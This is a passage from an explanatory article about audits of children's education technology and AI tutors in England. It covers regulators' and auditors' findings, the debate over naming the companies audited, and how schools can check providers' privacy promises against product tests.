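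The audit also covered only five tools, which aren't a representative sample of the market, and companies may have changed their products since August 2025. The 5Rights Foundation, which funded the audit, campaigns for stricter rules, but the observations of trackers and chatbot replies don't depend on political views, and another tester could repeat them.

The EDDS Institute had more access to the companies. It audited ten widely used platforms between September and December 2025 and described the results in evidence to the UK Parliament's Education Committee in May 2026. Its auditors read documents, inspected technical evidence, used the products as teachers and pupils, and interviewed company staff. They rated each of eight areas, including security, AI governance and safeguarding, as demonstrated, partly demonstrated or not evidenced. A good rating in one area couldn't offset failure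 in another, and the auditors treated a refusal of access as a risk in itself.

According to the evidence to Parliament, companies typically showed compliance through policies and statements rather than working controls. Several companies that processed children's data couldn't produce a complete impact assessment or much evidence of security testing. Governance of AI features was often weak or missing. The evidence doesn't give the number of companies, out of the ten, that had each problem, so it is hard to compare with the ICO's results.

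It describes two platforms in detail. The first offers maths and spelling games, collects limited data and has no generative AI. It passed, although its impact assessment was incomplete. The second records young children's development and uses AI to summarise their behaviour. It had strong security but received only a conditional pass, partly because of what the AI might infer about a child. A tutor that writes notes about a student's confidence would raise the same concern, even if the provider encrypted them well.

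The EDDS Institute concluded that the country needs independent audits of this kind. It has an interest in that conclusion, because its founder, Velislava Hillman, leads a team that carries out such audits.

### Whether schools should know the names

A school can't look up its supplier in the ICO's or the EDDS Institute's results, because neither body names the companies. The ICO anonymised its case studies and gave each company a confidential report. It also refused a request for the names of the companies it had audited in 2024, according to *IC-393131-T1Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests.

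Jen Persson, who runs the campaign group Defend Digital Me, welcomed the ICO's findings but objected to the secrecy. She said in Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* that schools would be "none the wiser which were breaking the law" and would not know how to tell those products from others in future. She added that many schools lack the capacity to discover such problems themselves.

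The British Educational Suppliers Association replied that the ICO had found "substantial evidence of good practice" among a relatively small number of companies. It accepted that some suppliers need to document and explain their use of data better, and said the sector was willing to be open and work with the regulator. The reply doesn't address Persson's point about names, and it makes the failings sound like paperwork, although some companies had used children's data without being able to show that this was lawful.

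There is a reasonable case for confidentiality in a voluntary scheme, because companies might refuse to take part if they expected the regulator to publish their failings, and then nobody would fix them. The EDDS Institute instead says it withholds names because of legal and market sensitivity and to avoid pre-empting regulators. But without those names, schools have less to go on when choosing among as many as 1,200 education technology businesses in England, by the government's estimate. Publishing the names of companies that hadn't fixed serious problems after a year would preserve most of the incentive to volunteer and give schools information they could use.

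A school can ask its tutor provider whether the ICO or anyone else has audited it, what the auditors recommended and what has changed since. A provider with good audit results has a strong incentive to share them.

### What documents and tests can each find

Reviewing a company's privacy policies and testing its product can produce very different results. MagicSchool advertised a 93% privacy rating from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that bases its ratings mainly on companies' published policies. When Atabey and colleagues opened a child's MagicSchool account, they found advertising cookies switched on.

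No test account, however, would have revealed that a company was selling anonymised pupil profiles, because the sale took place long after the data had left the browser. The ICO found that kind of use by reading records and questioning staff.

| Question | Reading documents | Using a test account |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tutor reuse personal remarks in later sessions? | Shows what the provider intends | Can prove that it does, but not that it never does |
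| Does the page contact advertising companies? | Cookie lists may be out of date | Shows direct contact from the browser |
| Who at the school can read a chat? | Shows the planned roles | Shows what each role can open |
| Does the provider use chats to develop products? | The best source, if the records are complete | Almost never shows this |
| How long does the model provider keep the text? | Depends on its terms and the account settings | Can't show this |

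The school should read the documents first so that the technician has specific promises to test. If the provider states that the tutor has no persistent memory, she tells it a fact and checks whether it recalls that fact in a later session. If the provider lists four subcontractors, she checks the network panel for a fifth address. A mismatch may come from an old policy or a setting the school chose rather than a lie, but the provider should explain it in writing before students start using the tutor.

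A school cannot verify some promises by reading a policy or using a test account, including deletion from backups and zero retention at the model provider. The invented school should ask for dated evidence of these: the model provider's written approval of zero retention, a screenshot of the storage setting, and a log showing that last month's transcripts were deleted. Someone at the provider could still fake a screenshot, so for a contract covering 1,000 students, the school could reasonably ask for a yearly independent audit of those systems and a copy of the results.
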